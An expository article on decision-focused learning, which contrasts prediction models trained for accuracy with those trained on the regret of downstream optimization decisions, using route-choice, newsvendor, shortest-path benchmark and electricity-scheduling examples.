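# Prediction models trained for accuracy and the decisions that depend on them

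## Prediction error and the cost of the resulting decision

Many automated systems make decisions in two steps. The first component, the upstream model, estimates unknown quantities, such as the travel time on each road or tomorrow's demand for bread. A second component, often an optimization program, then uses those estimates to pick a route or place an order. Operations researchers, who study such planning problems mathematically, call this arrangement "predict-then-optimize".

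Engineers usually fit the upstream model on a prediction loss, such as squared error, which measures how far predictions lie from the truth. They then pass the model's predictions to the decision step, which treats them as true. This two-stage training is convenient because a forecasting team can work without knowing what the forecast is for, and one forecast can serve several decisions. But the user of the system bears the consequences of the decision, which are measured by the decision loss, or regret. This is the extra cost of acting on the predictions instead of the true values, and a model with a lower prediction loss can have a higher regret. Decision-focused training therefore fits the upstream model on the cost of the decisions its predictions produce. It is a form of end-to-end training, in which several components train together on a score for the final output.

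In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) made a similar distinction for weather forecasts between quality, which is how well a forecast matches what later happens, and value, which is the benefit decision makers get from it.

### A choice between two routes

For a decision whose cost is linear, which covers shortest paths and many matching and ranking problems, Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on the subject, writes regret as

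regret = c·w∗(ĉ) − c·w∗(c)

Here c is the list of true costs, one for each thing the decision might use, and ĉ ("c-hat") is the list of predicted costs. A decision w is a list of amounts, and the dot means "multiply each cost by its amount and add up the results". w∗(ĉ) is the allowed decision that would be cheapest if the predicted costs were true, and w∗(c) is the cheapest under the true costs. The first term is therefore the true cost of the chosen decision, and the second is what the best decision would have cost. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) first formally defined this loss in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*.

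Suppose a van can take one of two routes. Route A costs 10, and the dispatcher knows this. Route B costs 9.5, but the dispatcher has only a forecast of its cost. The true cost vector is (10, 9.5), and the decision is either (1, 0) for route A or (0, 1) for route B.

| Forecast for B | Squared error | Route taken | True cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 0 | B | 9.5 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.36 | A | 10 | 0.5 |
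| 10.5 | 1 | A | 10 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 930.25 | A | 10 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 20.25 | B | 9.5 | 0 |

The forecast of 10.5 has a squared error of 1 and sends the van down the wrong road, with a regret of 0.5. The forecast of 5 has a squared error of 20.25 but causes no regret, because the decision depends only on which side of 10 the forecast falls. Larger problems have the same structure. The space of possible cost lists divides into regions, one for each best decision, and regret is zero as long as the prediction lands in the same region as the truth. *PolyStepOR* (2026) therefore observes that large errors may leave a decision unchanged, while small errors near a boundary can make it much worse. Because regret is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundaries, training on it requires special methods.

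A perfect prediction gives zero regret because, when ĉ equals c, the optimizer is solving the true problem and the two terms of the formula are equal. An imperfect prediction can also give zero regret, because many wrong cost lists have the same lowest-cost decision as the right one.

Accuracy does put a ceiling on regret. Liu gives the bound

regret ≤ (size of the feasible set) × (prediction error)

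where the feasible set is the collection of allowed decisions, its size is the largest distance between any two of them, and the prediction error is the distance between ĉ and c. The proof is short. Regret equals c·(w∗(ĉ) − w∗(c)). Replace c by (c − ĉ) + ĉ. The part that contains ĉ alone cannot be positive, because w∗(ĉ) is the cheapest decision under the predicted costs. Dropping it leaves (c − ĉ)·(w∗(ĉ) − w∗(c)), which is at most the product of the two lengths. With the forecast of 10.5, the dropped part is 10 − 10.5 = −0.5 and the remaining part is 1, which add up to the regret of 0.5. Measured in ordinary straight-line distance, the two decisions lie about 1.41 apart, so the ceiling is 1.41 for the forecast of 10.5 and 6.36 for the forecast of 5. The actual regrets are 0.5 and 0.

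Driving prediction error to zero also drives regret to zero, which is a good argument for two-stage training. The bound is much less useful for choosing between two imperfect models, and in the example, ranking them by the bound gives the wrong order.

Regret also doesn't change when every predicted cost is multiplied by the same positive number, because the same decision still has the lowest predicted cost. If the forecasts for routes A and B go from 10 and 5 to 30 and 15, the total squared error rises from 20.25 to 430.25, but the van still takes route B. Elmachtoub and Grigas describe their loss as "impervious to the scaling" of the prediction. Because regret doesn't tie a model's output to minutes or dollars, a model with excellent regret may produce numbers that shouldn't be read as travel times.

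The factor has to be positive. A forecast of zero for every cost makes all decisions tie, and Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that if the loss were calculated from the best of the tied decisions, a model could minimize it by predicting zero everywhere. Their working definition therefore uses the worst of the tied decisions.

Costs often remain random even after the model has used every available clue, and then even the best forecast leaves some regret. Suppose route B costs 7 on half of all days and 12 on the other half, with no way to tell the days apart in advance. Its average cost is 9.5, below route A's 10, so the van should always take B. With perfect hindsight, the van would take B on the days it costs 7 and A on the others, for an average cost of 8.5. The best possible forecast therefore has an average regret of 1, while a forecast that sends the van down A has an average regret of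 1.5. Only the difference of 0.5 is due to forecast error. Liu proves the general version of this split and also shows that when the cost is linear in the unknown quantities, the decision requires only their averages, so no model can do better than one that predicts those averages exactly.

The guarantee also assumes that nobody else reacts to the decision. In *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026) study a wildlife ranger who predicts where elephants are and sends out patrols, while poachers see both the patrols and the elephants. They prove that in some such games a less accurate forecast gives the ranger a better result than a more accurate one, and that in some a wrong forecast gives a better result than a correct one. The second result depends on how the ranger turns a forecast into a plan. A ranger who always picks the best patrol against the poachers'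 true response cannot, by definition, gain from a wrong forecast, but one who follows some other rule for computing an equilibrium may.

### Ordering stock when demand is uncertain

When the cost is nonlinear, a perfect forecast of the average can lead to a bad decision even if there are no opponents. The textbook example is the newsvendor problem, in which a shop must order stock before it knows demand.

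Let demand be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100. Each unit costs 2 to buy, unsold units are worthless, and each sale lost for want of stock costs 10. If the shop orders w units, its average cost is

2w + 10 × (average shortfall), where the average shortfall is (100 − w)² / 200.

A forecaster who knows this distribution perfectly and trains on squared error will predict the mean, 50. An order of 50 costs 100 to buy and leaves an average shortfall of 12.5 units, which adds 125, for a total of 225. An order of 80 costs 160 to buy and leaves an average shortfall of 2 units, which adds 20, for a total of 180. The shop that orders the mean therefore pays 25% more than it has to, even though more data would not make its forecast more accurate.

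An extra unit of stock costs 2 whether or not it sells, and saves 10 if a customer wants it. At an order of 50, the chance of that is one half, so the extra unit saves 5 on average and is worth buying. The shop should keep adding units until the chance falls to 20%, where the expected saving equals the unit's cost. That happens at an order of 80, the 80% quantile of demand, which is the level that demand stays below four times in five. Liu gives the general rule that, with unit cost c and lost-sale cost p, the best order is the quantile at (p − c)/p, here (10 − 2)/10. However, 80 is a poor forecast of demand, with a mean squared error of about 1,733, against 833 for the mean.

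The 45 units of extra cost are regret in a slightly different sense from that in the route example. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026), a study of the same problem, compares an order with the best order for the demand distribution, since no shop can know tomorrow's demand. With perfect hindsight, the shop would buy exactly what it sells and pay 100 on average. Compared with that, the regret is 125 for ordering the mean and 80 for ordering the quantile.

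For a single product, the shop can solve this problem by training a model to predict the 80% quantile of demand instead. The only cost information needed for training is the ratio that determines the quantile. But Liu reports cases with several products in which no single-number forecast of each product's demand leads to the best order, so the planner needs the full distribution.

### Three sources of mismatch

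The two examples suggest that quite different faults can make prediction loss diverge from regret. Three recur in practice: a misspecified model that is accurate where accuracy matters less to the decision, a forecast of the wrong statistic, and a component metric that does not reflect how the component's output will be used. Distinguishing them is useful because they have different remedies.

A model family is misspecified if it cannot represent the true relation, no matter how much data it is trained on. A common example is a straight line fitted to a curve. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal definition. The data follow some distribution P, and the family has a distribution P_θ for each setting θ of its parameters. The family is well specified if P_θ equals P for some θ, and misspecified otherwise.

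Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with a small example. A traveler chooses between two edges of a network using one feature, x, which ranges from 0 to 2. The true costs are curves, but the model can fit only one straight line per edge. The traveler should switch edges at a point between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9. Least squares produces lines that run close to all 20 data points but cross far from that interval, so the traveler takes the wrong edge whenever x falls between the crossing and the correct switching point. Lines fitted to minimize regret don't resemble the data, but they lead to the right choice at all 20 points. Straight lines can't match the curves everywhere, and least squares distributes the errors without regard to where the two costs are close. Minimizing regret moves the errors to places where the costs differ so much that an error doesn't change the choice.

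*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) argues that misspecification "arises generically", so what matters is how large it is. Elmachtoub and colleagues find that fitting a model to minimize decision cost helps when the model family is wrong enough, but that ordinary fitting can do better when the family is nearly right. The other remedy is a more flexible model, if there is enough data to fit one.

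Forecasting the wrong statistic is a different fault, because even unlimited data and an unlimited model would not correct it. The best forecast under any given loss is a particular summary of the uncertain quantity. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) shows that this is the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error, and a quantile for an asymmetric piecewise linear loss. To show how badly a careless choice can mislead, Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knew the process forecast the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The price had a long upper tail, so its median was less than half its mean, and the statistician did worse on absolute error because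 they had forecast the mean instead of the median. Gneiting recommends specifying the loss or the statistic before anyone makes a forecast.

Multiplying two accurate forecasts can also produce the wrong statistic. Suppose a depot serves one customer, who orders 10 parcels on rainy days and 2 on dry days. Delivery takes 30 minutes per parcel in the rain and 10 minutes otherwise. If half of all days are rainy, the averages are 6 parcels and 20 minutes per parcel, and a planner who multiplies them expects 120 minutes of delivery a day. The true average is 160, because the large orders come on the slow days. A second depot that takes 25 minutes per parcel in any weather would average 150, so a planner who compares 150 with 120 chooses the worse depot, even though both forecasts of the averages were perfect.

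Cameron, Hartford and colleagues (2021), in *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing*, prove that losses of this kind can grow without limit as such problems get larger, and that they vanish if the two quantities are independent given what the model observes. They also simulated the depot problem with 20 customers and 20 candidate sites, half of which had travel times that moved with demand. Two-stage training fell further behind end-to-end training as the correlation rose. When the correlation was negative, the estimates were also badly off, but the two-stage planner still tended to choose the right site. They conclude that an estimate causes a loss only if it is "wrong in a direction that causes a change in decision". The depot results come from synthetic data. Cameron and colleagues found many published applications that multiply demand by travel cost, but none with the raw data needed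 to measure the loss.

The remaining fault is in how models are evaluated. Forecasting competitions have long relied on component metrics, which score one module alone, rather than system metrics, which score what the whole system achieves. In *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, Petropoulos, Wang and Disney object that these competitions measure accuracy and bias while "ignoring utility metrics". A team that selects models by a component metric can pick the wrong one even if each model is sound.

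Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran seven forecasting methods on Walmart food sales from the M5 forecasting competition and fed each forecast into a simulated stock system, with a cost of 1 for each unsold unit and 5 for each unit short. A recurrent neural network had the lowest root mean squared error, 2.207, followed by a convolutional network at 2.260, but the convolutional network had the lower daily cost, 3.674 against 3.704. When each unit short cost 2 instead, the recurrent network had the lower cost. These cost differences are under 2%, come from one product department over 28 days, and may well be noise. Across all seven methods, more accurate forecasts mostly led to lower costs. The naive forecast, which repeats yesterday's sales, had the largest error and the highest cost.

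A larger problem in that simulation, affecting all seven methods, is that the system orders the forecast quantity whatever a shortage costs. When a shortage costs five times as much as holding stock, the best order is roughly the 83% quantile of demand, and even the best method met only 63% of demand. Choosing a better method among the seven would not fix this, because the system would still order the wrong statistic. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, used quantile forecasts on M5 data and still found that the best method may not be the most accurate one where lost sales cost more than holding stock. This was most likely for products that sell only occasionally.

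### When the data change

All of these comparisons assume that the data a model is used on resembles its training data. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) gives a minimal example. Every training sample lies at or below a threshold, so the correct decision is always 1, and a policy trained on those labels tends to output 1 for every sample. The test samples then shift upward. A policy trained with a safety margin loses some value on training samples near the threshold but violates the constraint far less often after the shift.

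Even a large shift may not change the best decision. In one of Liu's examples, a route's cost rises by 5 under conditions where it was already the more expensive route. The change is large by standard statistical distances, but the best route stays the same.

The van example also shows the opposite case. Suppose roadworks raise the true cost of route B from 9.5 to 12 while the forecasts stay the same. The forecast of 10.5 now correctly sends the van down A, with no regret. The forecast of 5 still sends it down B, with a regret of 2. Before the roadworks, the forecast of 5 had no regret, so someone checking only regret could not have distinguished it from a perfect forecast, but its squared error would have revealed the difference.

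## Choosing routes and scheduling electricity from predictions

Most modern prediction models learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. Squared error suits this method because it changes gradually with the forecast. If the forecast for route B is 10.5 and its true cost is 9.5, a slightly lower forecast has a slightly lower squared error. Regret doesn't suit the method because it changes only when the forecast crosses 10. Its gradient is zero on both sides of 10 and undefined at 10.

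Larger networks have the same problem. Suppose a van crosses a grid of 5 by 5 junctions from the northwest corner to the southeast, driving only south or east. The predicted costs of the 40 road segments can vary continuously, but there are only 70 possible routes, so a small change in the predictions almost never changes the route. *Decision-Focused Learning: Foundations, State of the Art, Benchmark and Future Opportunities*, a survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2024), explains that this holds for every linear program (an optimization problem with a linear cost and linear constraints), because there is always a best solution at one of the finitely many corners of the feasible set.

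The survey breaks the gradient into three factors: how regret changes with the decision, how the decision changes with the predictions, and how the predictions change with the model's parameters. The first and third are easy to calculate, but the second is zero almost everywhere, which makes the product zero. Researchers have avoided this problem by replacing regret with a loss that has a more useful gradient, smoothing the optimizer, or perturbing the predictions.

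### Replacing regret with SPO+

Elmachtoub and Grigas train on SPO+ (named after "Smart Predict, then Optimize"), a surrogate loss that is smoother than regret and used in its place. They derive it from regret in three steps, none of which can lower the value, so SPO+ is never smaller than regret.

Write z(c) for the lowest possible cost under the true costs and z(ĉ) for the lowest possible cost under the predicted ones. The chosen decision w∗(ĉ) has a predicted cost of exactly z(ĉ), so subtracting α times that cost and adding it back changes nothing, whatever number α is:

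regret = [c·w∗(ĉ) − αĉ·w∗(ĉ)] + αz(ĉ) − z(c)

The first step replaces the bracket with the largest value that c·w − αĉ·w takes over all allowed decisions w. Since the chosen decision is one of these, the result can't be smaller. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that with the best choice of α this step adds nothing to the loss. The second step sets α to 2 for every training case, because a separate α for each would be awkward to optimize. The third replaces z(ĉ) with ĉ·w∗(c), the predicted cost of the decision that is truly best, which can't be less than the lowest predicted cost. The result is

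SPO+ = max over w of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w∗(c) − z(c)

The third step makes the loss a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the predictions, so it has no false minima where training could get stuck.

In the two-route example, the true costs are (10, 9.5). If the forecast for route B is 10.5, the predicted costs are (10, 10.5), and c − 2ĉ is (−10, −11.5). The largest value is −10, from route A. Route B has the lower true cost, so the second term is twice its predicted cost, 2 × 10.5 = 21, and the third is its true cost, 9.5. SPO+ is therefore −10 + 21 − 9.5 = 1.5, while the regret is 0.5. If the forecast for route B is 5, c − 2ĉ is (−10, −0.5), the largest value is −0.5, and SPO+ is −0.5 + 10 − 9.5 = 0.

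The formula can be rearranged using the costs 2ĉ − c, which are the predictions with their errors doubled. SPO+ is how much more the truly best route costs than the cheapest one under these exaggerated costs. Route B, the truly best route, has a forecast of 10.5, which is 1 too high, so its exaggerated cost is 11.5. Route A's is 10, so SPO+ is 1.5.

| Forecast for B | Regret | SPO+ | Slope of SPO+ |
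|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 10.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 10.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 60.5 | 2 |

The loss has a usable slope wherever the van takes the wrong route. Its subgradient, which plays the role of a gradient for functions with kinks, is

2 × (w∗(c) − w∗(2ĉ − c))

At a forecast of 10.5, the slope is 2 × ((0, 1) − (1, 0)) = (−2, 2), so a training step raises the forecast for A and lowers the forecast for B. If the dispatcher knows the cost of A and only the forecast for B can change, steps of a tenth of the slope lower B's forecast from 10.5 to 10.3, 10.1, 9.9 and then 9.7, where SPO+ is zero and training stops. Each step requires only one extra run of the optimizer, on the costs 2ĉ − c.

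The van switches to the right route when the forecast falls to 10, but training continues because SPO+ reaches zero only at 9.75, where doubling the forecast's error would leave the decision unchanged. Support vector machines, a standard tool for sorting cases into two classes, use a similar safety margin. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that for two-class problems, regret equals the number of wrong labels and SPO+ equals the "hinge loss" used to train support vector machines.

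SPO+ is a substitute for regret, and minimizing it doesn't always minimize regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that it does when data is unlimited, the model is unrestricted, the mean costs have a single best decision, and the costs have a continuous distribution that covers all values and is symmetric about its mean. Under those conditions, SPO+ has no advantage over squared error, because the mean is the best forecast under both.

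SPO+ can lead to the wrong route when these conditions aren't met. In the earlier case, route B costs 7 on half of all days and 12 on the other half. These costs are symmetric about their mean but not continuous, since they take only two values. The average SPO+ loss is at its minimum of 2.5 for every forecast between 8.5 and 11, so training could settle on 10.5. That forecast sends the van down A every day, even though B is cheaper on average. Squared error is minimized only at 9.5, which leads to the right route. Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example, and another in which the costs are continuous but not symmetric.

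### Smoothing the optimizer or perturbing its inputs

Another approach keeps the actual decision cost as the loss and changes the optimizer so that its decisions move gradually. Suppose the dispatcher can split a load between the two routes, sending a share x down B. A smoothing term, (1 − x)² + x², penalizes putting everything on one route. If b is the forecast for B, the planner minimizes

10(1 − x) + bx + (1 − x)² + x²

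At the best split, moving slightly more of the load to B leaves the total unchanged, so b − 10 + 4x − 2 = 0, or x = 0.5 + (10 − b)/4. With a forecast of 10.5, the planner sends 37.5% of the load down B. Lowering the forecast by 0.1 raises that share by 2.5 percentage points and lowers the true transport cost by 0.0125, so the gradient is nonzero and gradient descent can use it.

With many variables and constraints, there is usually no such formula for x. The best decision must still satisfy a set of equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. When a forecast changes slightly, the decision has to change so that these equations still hold. Differentiating them then gives a system of linear equations whose solution is the rate at which the decision changes with the forecast. Mandi and colleagues trace the use of a squared smoothing term for linear programs to 2019 work by Wilder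 and colleagues, who removed the term after training.

Heavier smoothing lets training correct a wider range of forecasts, but it trains the model for a planner that splits loads, which the real planner may not do. In the example, the share on B falls to zero when the forecast reaches 12, and beyond that point the gradient is zero again, so a forecast of 40 gets no correction. SPO+ still has a slope of 2 there. With a smoothing term one-twentieth as large, the gradient would be zero beyond 10.1.

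Perturbation methods run the unmodified optimizer again on altered predictions. One such method, differentiation of blackbox solvers (DBB), adds δ times the true costs to the predicted costs and checks whether the decision changes. With δ = 2 and a forecast of 10.5 for B, the costs become (10, 10.5) + 2 × (10, 9.5) = (30, 29.5), and the van switches to B. DBB divides the change in the decision by δ to get the gradient, (−0.5, 0.5), which again lowers the forecast for B. If δ were 0.5, the van would stay on A and the gradient would be zero. If the forecast for B were 40, δ would have to exceed 60 for the van to switch.

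Other methods add random noise to the predictions many times, solve the problem each time and average the decisions. If the noise on the forecast for B follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the van takes B in 31% of the runs when the forecast is 10.5 and in 34% when it is 10.4. The average changes smoothly with the forecast, even though each run picks a single route. Very small noise makes the gradient estimate erratic, while large noise blurs the differences between decisions.

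Random perturbation works with any optimizer, because the training program needs only the optimizer's solutions. Like DBB and the smoothed optimizer, it can also be used in the middle of a larger model. SPO+ requires the optimizer to be the last step, the cost to be linear, and the training data to contain the true costs.

All these methods are slow if each solution takes a long time to compute. Mandi and colleagues describe a shortcut in which the training program stores past solutions and usually reuses the best of them. Solving the problem again for only 5% of the predictions is often enough.

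### The part of an error that affects the decision

The methods above treat the regret gradient as something to approximate. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, derive it exactly for a class of smooth problems. The planner there minimizes a known curved cost plus the predicted linear cost, subject to linear constraints. Their theorem requires that

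- the known cost curves upward in every direction,
- the active constraints, meaning those the decision meets with no slack, do not duplicate one another,
- relaxing any active inequality constraint would lower the planner's cost.

Together these conditions ensure that a small change in the predictions leaves the same constraints active. The theorem then states that

gradient of regret = P(ĉ − c), with P = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹Jᵀ(JH⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹JH⁻¹

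Here H is the matrix of the known cost's curvatures, and each row of J describes one active constraint. The gradient of squared error is proportional to the prediction error ĉ − c. P rescales that error and removes the part that can't affect the decision as long as the same constraints stay active.

In the split-load example, a forecast of 10.5 gives a prediction error of (0, 1). P removes the part that raises both routes' forecasts equally, (0.5, 0.5), which doesn't affect the split because the whole load has to go somewhere. It keeps the rest, (−0.5, 0.5), which lowers A's forecast relative to B's. Dividing this by the curvature, 2, gives a regret gradient of (−0.25, 0.25) if the smoothing term counts as a real cost.

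The proof uses the KKT conditions twice. Differentiating them shows that the derivative of the decision with respect to the predictions is −P. Under the same conditions, the slope of the known cost, the predicted costs, and a combination of the active constraints sum to zero. The slope of the true cost at the chosen decision is therefore c − ĉ minus that combination. Multiplying this slope by −P gives P(ĉ − c), because P times any combination of active constraints is zero.

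For shortest paths and other linear programs, the first condition fails because a linear cost has no curvature. Lee and colleagues add a small quadratic smoothing term, as Wilder and colleagues did, but the gradient can remain weak over large regions. Their method, PEAR, therefore adds back some of the error that the projection removed, scaled to a tenth of the length of the remaining gradient. Its benchmark results support this mixture rather than the pure regret gradient. An error irrelevant under one set of constraints can matter under another, and in their tests with altered constraints, training on squared error often beat every decision-focused method.

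### Results on the shortest-path benchmark

Lee and colleagues compared six training methods on the 5-by-5 grid. They generated the cost of each road segment from five features by taking a weighted sum, raising it to a power and adding a constant. The prediction model was linear, so the power determines how badly misspecified it is. The true relation is close to a straight line over most of the data at a power of 2 and strongly curved at 8. They trained each model on 1,000 cases and tested it on another 500. The table gives regret as a percentage of the cost of the best routes, averaged over five random seeds.

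| Training method | Power 2 | Power 4 | Power 6 | Power 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.135 | 1.97 | 6.56 | 15.4 |
| SPO+ | 0.120 | 0.76 | 2.28 | 4.4 |
| Random perturbation (PFYL) | 0.177 | 0.95 | 2.44 | 5.2 |
| DBB | 0.509 | 2.13 | 7.00 | 14.8 |
| Comparison with neighboring corners (LAVA) | 0.104 | 0.85 | 2.48 | 6.2 |
| Projected error (PEAR) | 0.104 | 0.77 | 2.14 | 4.2 |

When the relation is nearly linear, squared error and SPO+ perform about equally well. Their regrets of 0.135% and 0.120% differ by less than the variation between seeds, about 0.04 points for each. At a power of 8, training with squared error leads to van routes that cost 15.4% more than the best ones, compared with 4.4% more for SPO+. That difference is much larger than the variation between seeds, about 3 points for squared error and 1.5 for SPO+.

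But training on decisions doesn't guarantee a good result. On the grid, DBB had barely lower regret than squared error at a power of 8 and nearly four times as much at a power of 2. On the paper's other synthetic task, packing a knapsack from 100 items of uncertain value, DBB had about half the regret of squared error at a power of 8 (1.08% against 2.29%) but five times as much at a power of 2. A team that tried only DBB on the grid might conclude that decision-focused training doesn't help, when the problem is how DBB approximates the gradient.

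Squared error was also the fastest method to train, taking 6 to 9 seconds on the grid, against 42 to 49 seconds for SPO+ and 24 to 38 for PEAR. These times are trivial for a small grid, but if a single routing problem takes minutes to solve, every extra call to the optimizer adds minutes to training.

Random noise in the costs narrows SPO+'s relative advantage. At a power of 8, regret rose to 20.7% for squared error and 10.5% for SPO+ when Lee and colleagues multiplied each cost by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The difference was still about 10 points, compared with 11 without noise. Much of the added regret for both methods probably comes from variation that no forecast could have anticipated.

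Both squared error and the linear model contribute to the 15.4%. In their original experiments on the same kind of grid, Elmachtoub and Grigas ran 50 simulations for each setting and included random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curved relations. The forests were trained without any information about the routing problem. They mostly did worse than a linear model trained on SPO+ when there were 100 or 1,000 training cases, but about as well with 5,000. So with enough data, a more flexible model can substitute for a decision-focused loss. When the true relation was linear or nearly linear, SPO+ and squared error performed similarly, with squared error slightly better if the costs were noisy.

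Researchers had been testing their methods on different datasets, so Mandi and colleagues made a broader comparison of eleven methods on seven problems. Besides the grid and the knapsack, the problems include choosing investments, scheduling machines when energy prices are uncertain and finding paths across video game maps. But all seven have linear costs, and five use a linear prediction model. Linear models are often misspecified, so averages over such benchmarks may overstate the benefits of decision-focused training.

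The survey recommends decision-focused training wherever there is uncertainty, whether from random variation or lack of knowledge, and predicts that it will outperform training for accuracy in most real applications. This is too broad, because random variation alone gives no reason to abandon squared error when costs are linear. In that case, the decision depends only on the average costs. The survey itself notes that decision-focused training may do worse when the model family is right, because its gradients are approximations.

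Results are also weaker on real data than on synthetic grids. Lee and colleagues tested portfolio selection on S&P 100 shares from 2010 to 2024. Regret, measured in the same relative way, was 90.8% for squared error and 85.4% for PEAR. PEAR's result varied by about 7 percentage points between random seeds. Both methods chose portfolios far worse than the best one in hindsight because share returns are so hard to predict. On routing, Mandi and colleagues cite a study of delivery planning that found no advantage for decision-focused training. The researchers attributed this to a lack of data, as they had fewer than 200 examples.

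### Scheduling generators for the next day

Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) gave an early demonstration with real electricity data in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*. They studied a grid operator who must decide today how much power to generate in each hour of tomorrow. Too little generation is much worse than too much, so they set a penalty of 50 for each unit of shortage and 0.5 for each unit of excess. They added half the square of the gap between generation and demand, and limited how fast output could change from one hour to the next. They describe these penalties as reasonable proxies for an operator's economic costs, so the savings they report are reductions in a penalty score, not in a utility's actual costs.

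The 100-to-1 ratio makes this a version of the newsvendor problem. If only the two linear penalties applied, the best output for each hour would be the 99% quantile of demand, since 50/(50 + 0.5) is about 0.99.

Donti and colleagues trained a neural network on seven years of grid records and tested it on the following 1.75 years. The network predicted demand for each hour of the next day from the previous day's demand and temperatures, the next day's temperature forecast, and markers for weekends, holidays and the time of year. For the two-stage baseline, they trained the network on squared error and gave the scheduler its predictions and the typical size of its errors. The scheduler modeled the errors as normally distributed with constant spread and chose the output with the lowest expected penalty.

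This baseline was fair because the scheduler already accounted for the unequal penalties and did not simply match generation to average demand. Its demand model was still misspecified, because it assumed a normal distribution with constant spread. Donti and colleagues knew that real demand does not follow this distribution, but the assumption is common in practice and makes the expected penalty easy to calculate. The error mattered most in the upper tail, where shortages are heavily penalized.

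For decision-focused training, they started from the baseline network and adjusted its parameters to lower the penalties its schedules incurred. To compute the gradient, they approximated the scheduling problem near its solution with a problem that has a quadratic objective, then differentiated that problem's KKT conditions. The squared term in the penalty provides curvature, so the schedule changes smoothly with the forecast without artificial smoothing.

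Over ten runs, the decision-trained network had penalties 38.6% lower than the baseline on the test years. Its demand forecasts were less accurate than those of the baseline, which was trained for accuracy, but they led to schedules that avoided expensive shortages.

Donti and colleagues also tried a simpler method that kept squared error but periodically gave more weight to the training cases that had led to high penalties. The decision-trained network beat this version by only 8.6%. Together, the two figures imply that reweighting alone cut the penalty by about a third, which is most of the total gain. However, the results of reweighting varied greatly from run to run, and the method works only if each penalty can be traced to a single decision. A network that mapped the inputs straight to a schedule, with no optimizer, failed to learn the limits on how fast output could change, and performed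 poorly even when the researchers ignored those limits.

Results were less certain for the paper's second task, charging and discharging a battery to profit from changing electricity prices. These prices are harder to forecast than demand because they sometimes spike. Decision-focused training had the better average in all four settings tested, but the improvements were not statistically significant. The clearest difference was in how much results varied between runs. In one setting, the average loss fell from 131 to 95.9, and its spread across ten runs fell from 145 to 29.8. In simulated inventory problems, where Donti and colleagues knew the true relation, ordinary statistical fitting of a linear model did best when that relation was linear, and decision-focused training did best otherwise.

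Later work has extended the approach to other parts of the power system. A 2022 study described by Mandi and colleagues used SPO+ to predict prices for scheduling energy storage and reported lower regret. In 2023, one group trained wind forecasts directly on the cost of operating the grid. Another included the market's price-setting calculation in the training of an electricity price forecaster, which outperformed conventional forecasting.

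Two other papers also study the generator problem. *End-to-End Stochastic Optimization with Energy-Based Model* (2022) replaces the differentiated optimizer with a learned function that approximates the cost of each possible schedule, and reports that this is an effective substitute. It argues that networks that output schedules directly perform poorly because they need a great deal of data to learn the structure of the optimization problem from scratch. *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (2025) changes the task so that the operator sees demand for the first few hours, updates the forecast and reschedules the rest of the day. It uses the same data and network design as Donti and colleagues, so it does not test whether their 38.6% saving would hold on another grid.

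## A one-threshold decision where accuracy training wins

On the shortest-path grid, squared error did about as well as SPO+ when the linear model was nearly right. When a model is exactly right, squared error can do much better than training directly on regret. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) show this in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* with a problem that has only one unknown number.

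In terms of the van, suppose route A costs 10 − Y and route B costs 10 + Y, so B is cheaper when Y is negative. Before the van leaves, the dispatcher sees a traffic reading x, which is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. Y equals x plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The dispatcher knows that the average of Y rises one for one with x but doesn't know where it crosses zero, and so fits the model

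predicted Y = x − θ

The van takes route B when the reading is at or below the threshold θ and the other route when it is above. The true value of θ is 0.

If the dispatcher sets the threshold θ at 0.2, the van wrongly takes B for readings between 0 and 0.2. At a reading of x, this mistake costs 2x on average, because B costs 10 + x and A costs 10 − x. Readings have a density of 1/2, so the average regret over all days is the integral of 2x × 1/2 from 0 to θ, which is θ²/2, or 0.02 when θ is 0.2. The formula is the same for thresholds below zero.

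Least squares chooses the θ that minimizes the sum of (Y − x + θ)² over past days. Setting the derivative to zero gives the average of x − Y, which is minus the average of the noise. Over n days, this estimate has mean 0 and variance σ²/n. Average regret is half the average of θ², so

average regret = σ²/(2n)

With σ = 1, the dispatcher's average regret is 0.005 after 100 days and half that after 200.

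### Why minimizing regret learns more slowly

The alternative, direct regret minimization, is to choose the threshold that would have given the lowest total cost on past days. Suppose there are four past days, with readings of −0.6, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and values of Y of −0.4, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. Least squares gives θ = 0.025, with a regret of about 0.0003. But every threshold from −0.1 up to 0.2 sends the van down the cheaper route on all four days, so all of these thresholds tie under direct regret minimization. Hu and colleagues break such ties by taking the lowest value, which here is −0.1, with a regret of 0.005. They also tried the midpoint and found it made little difference.

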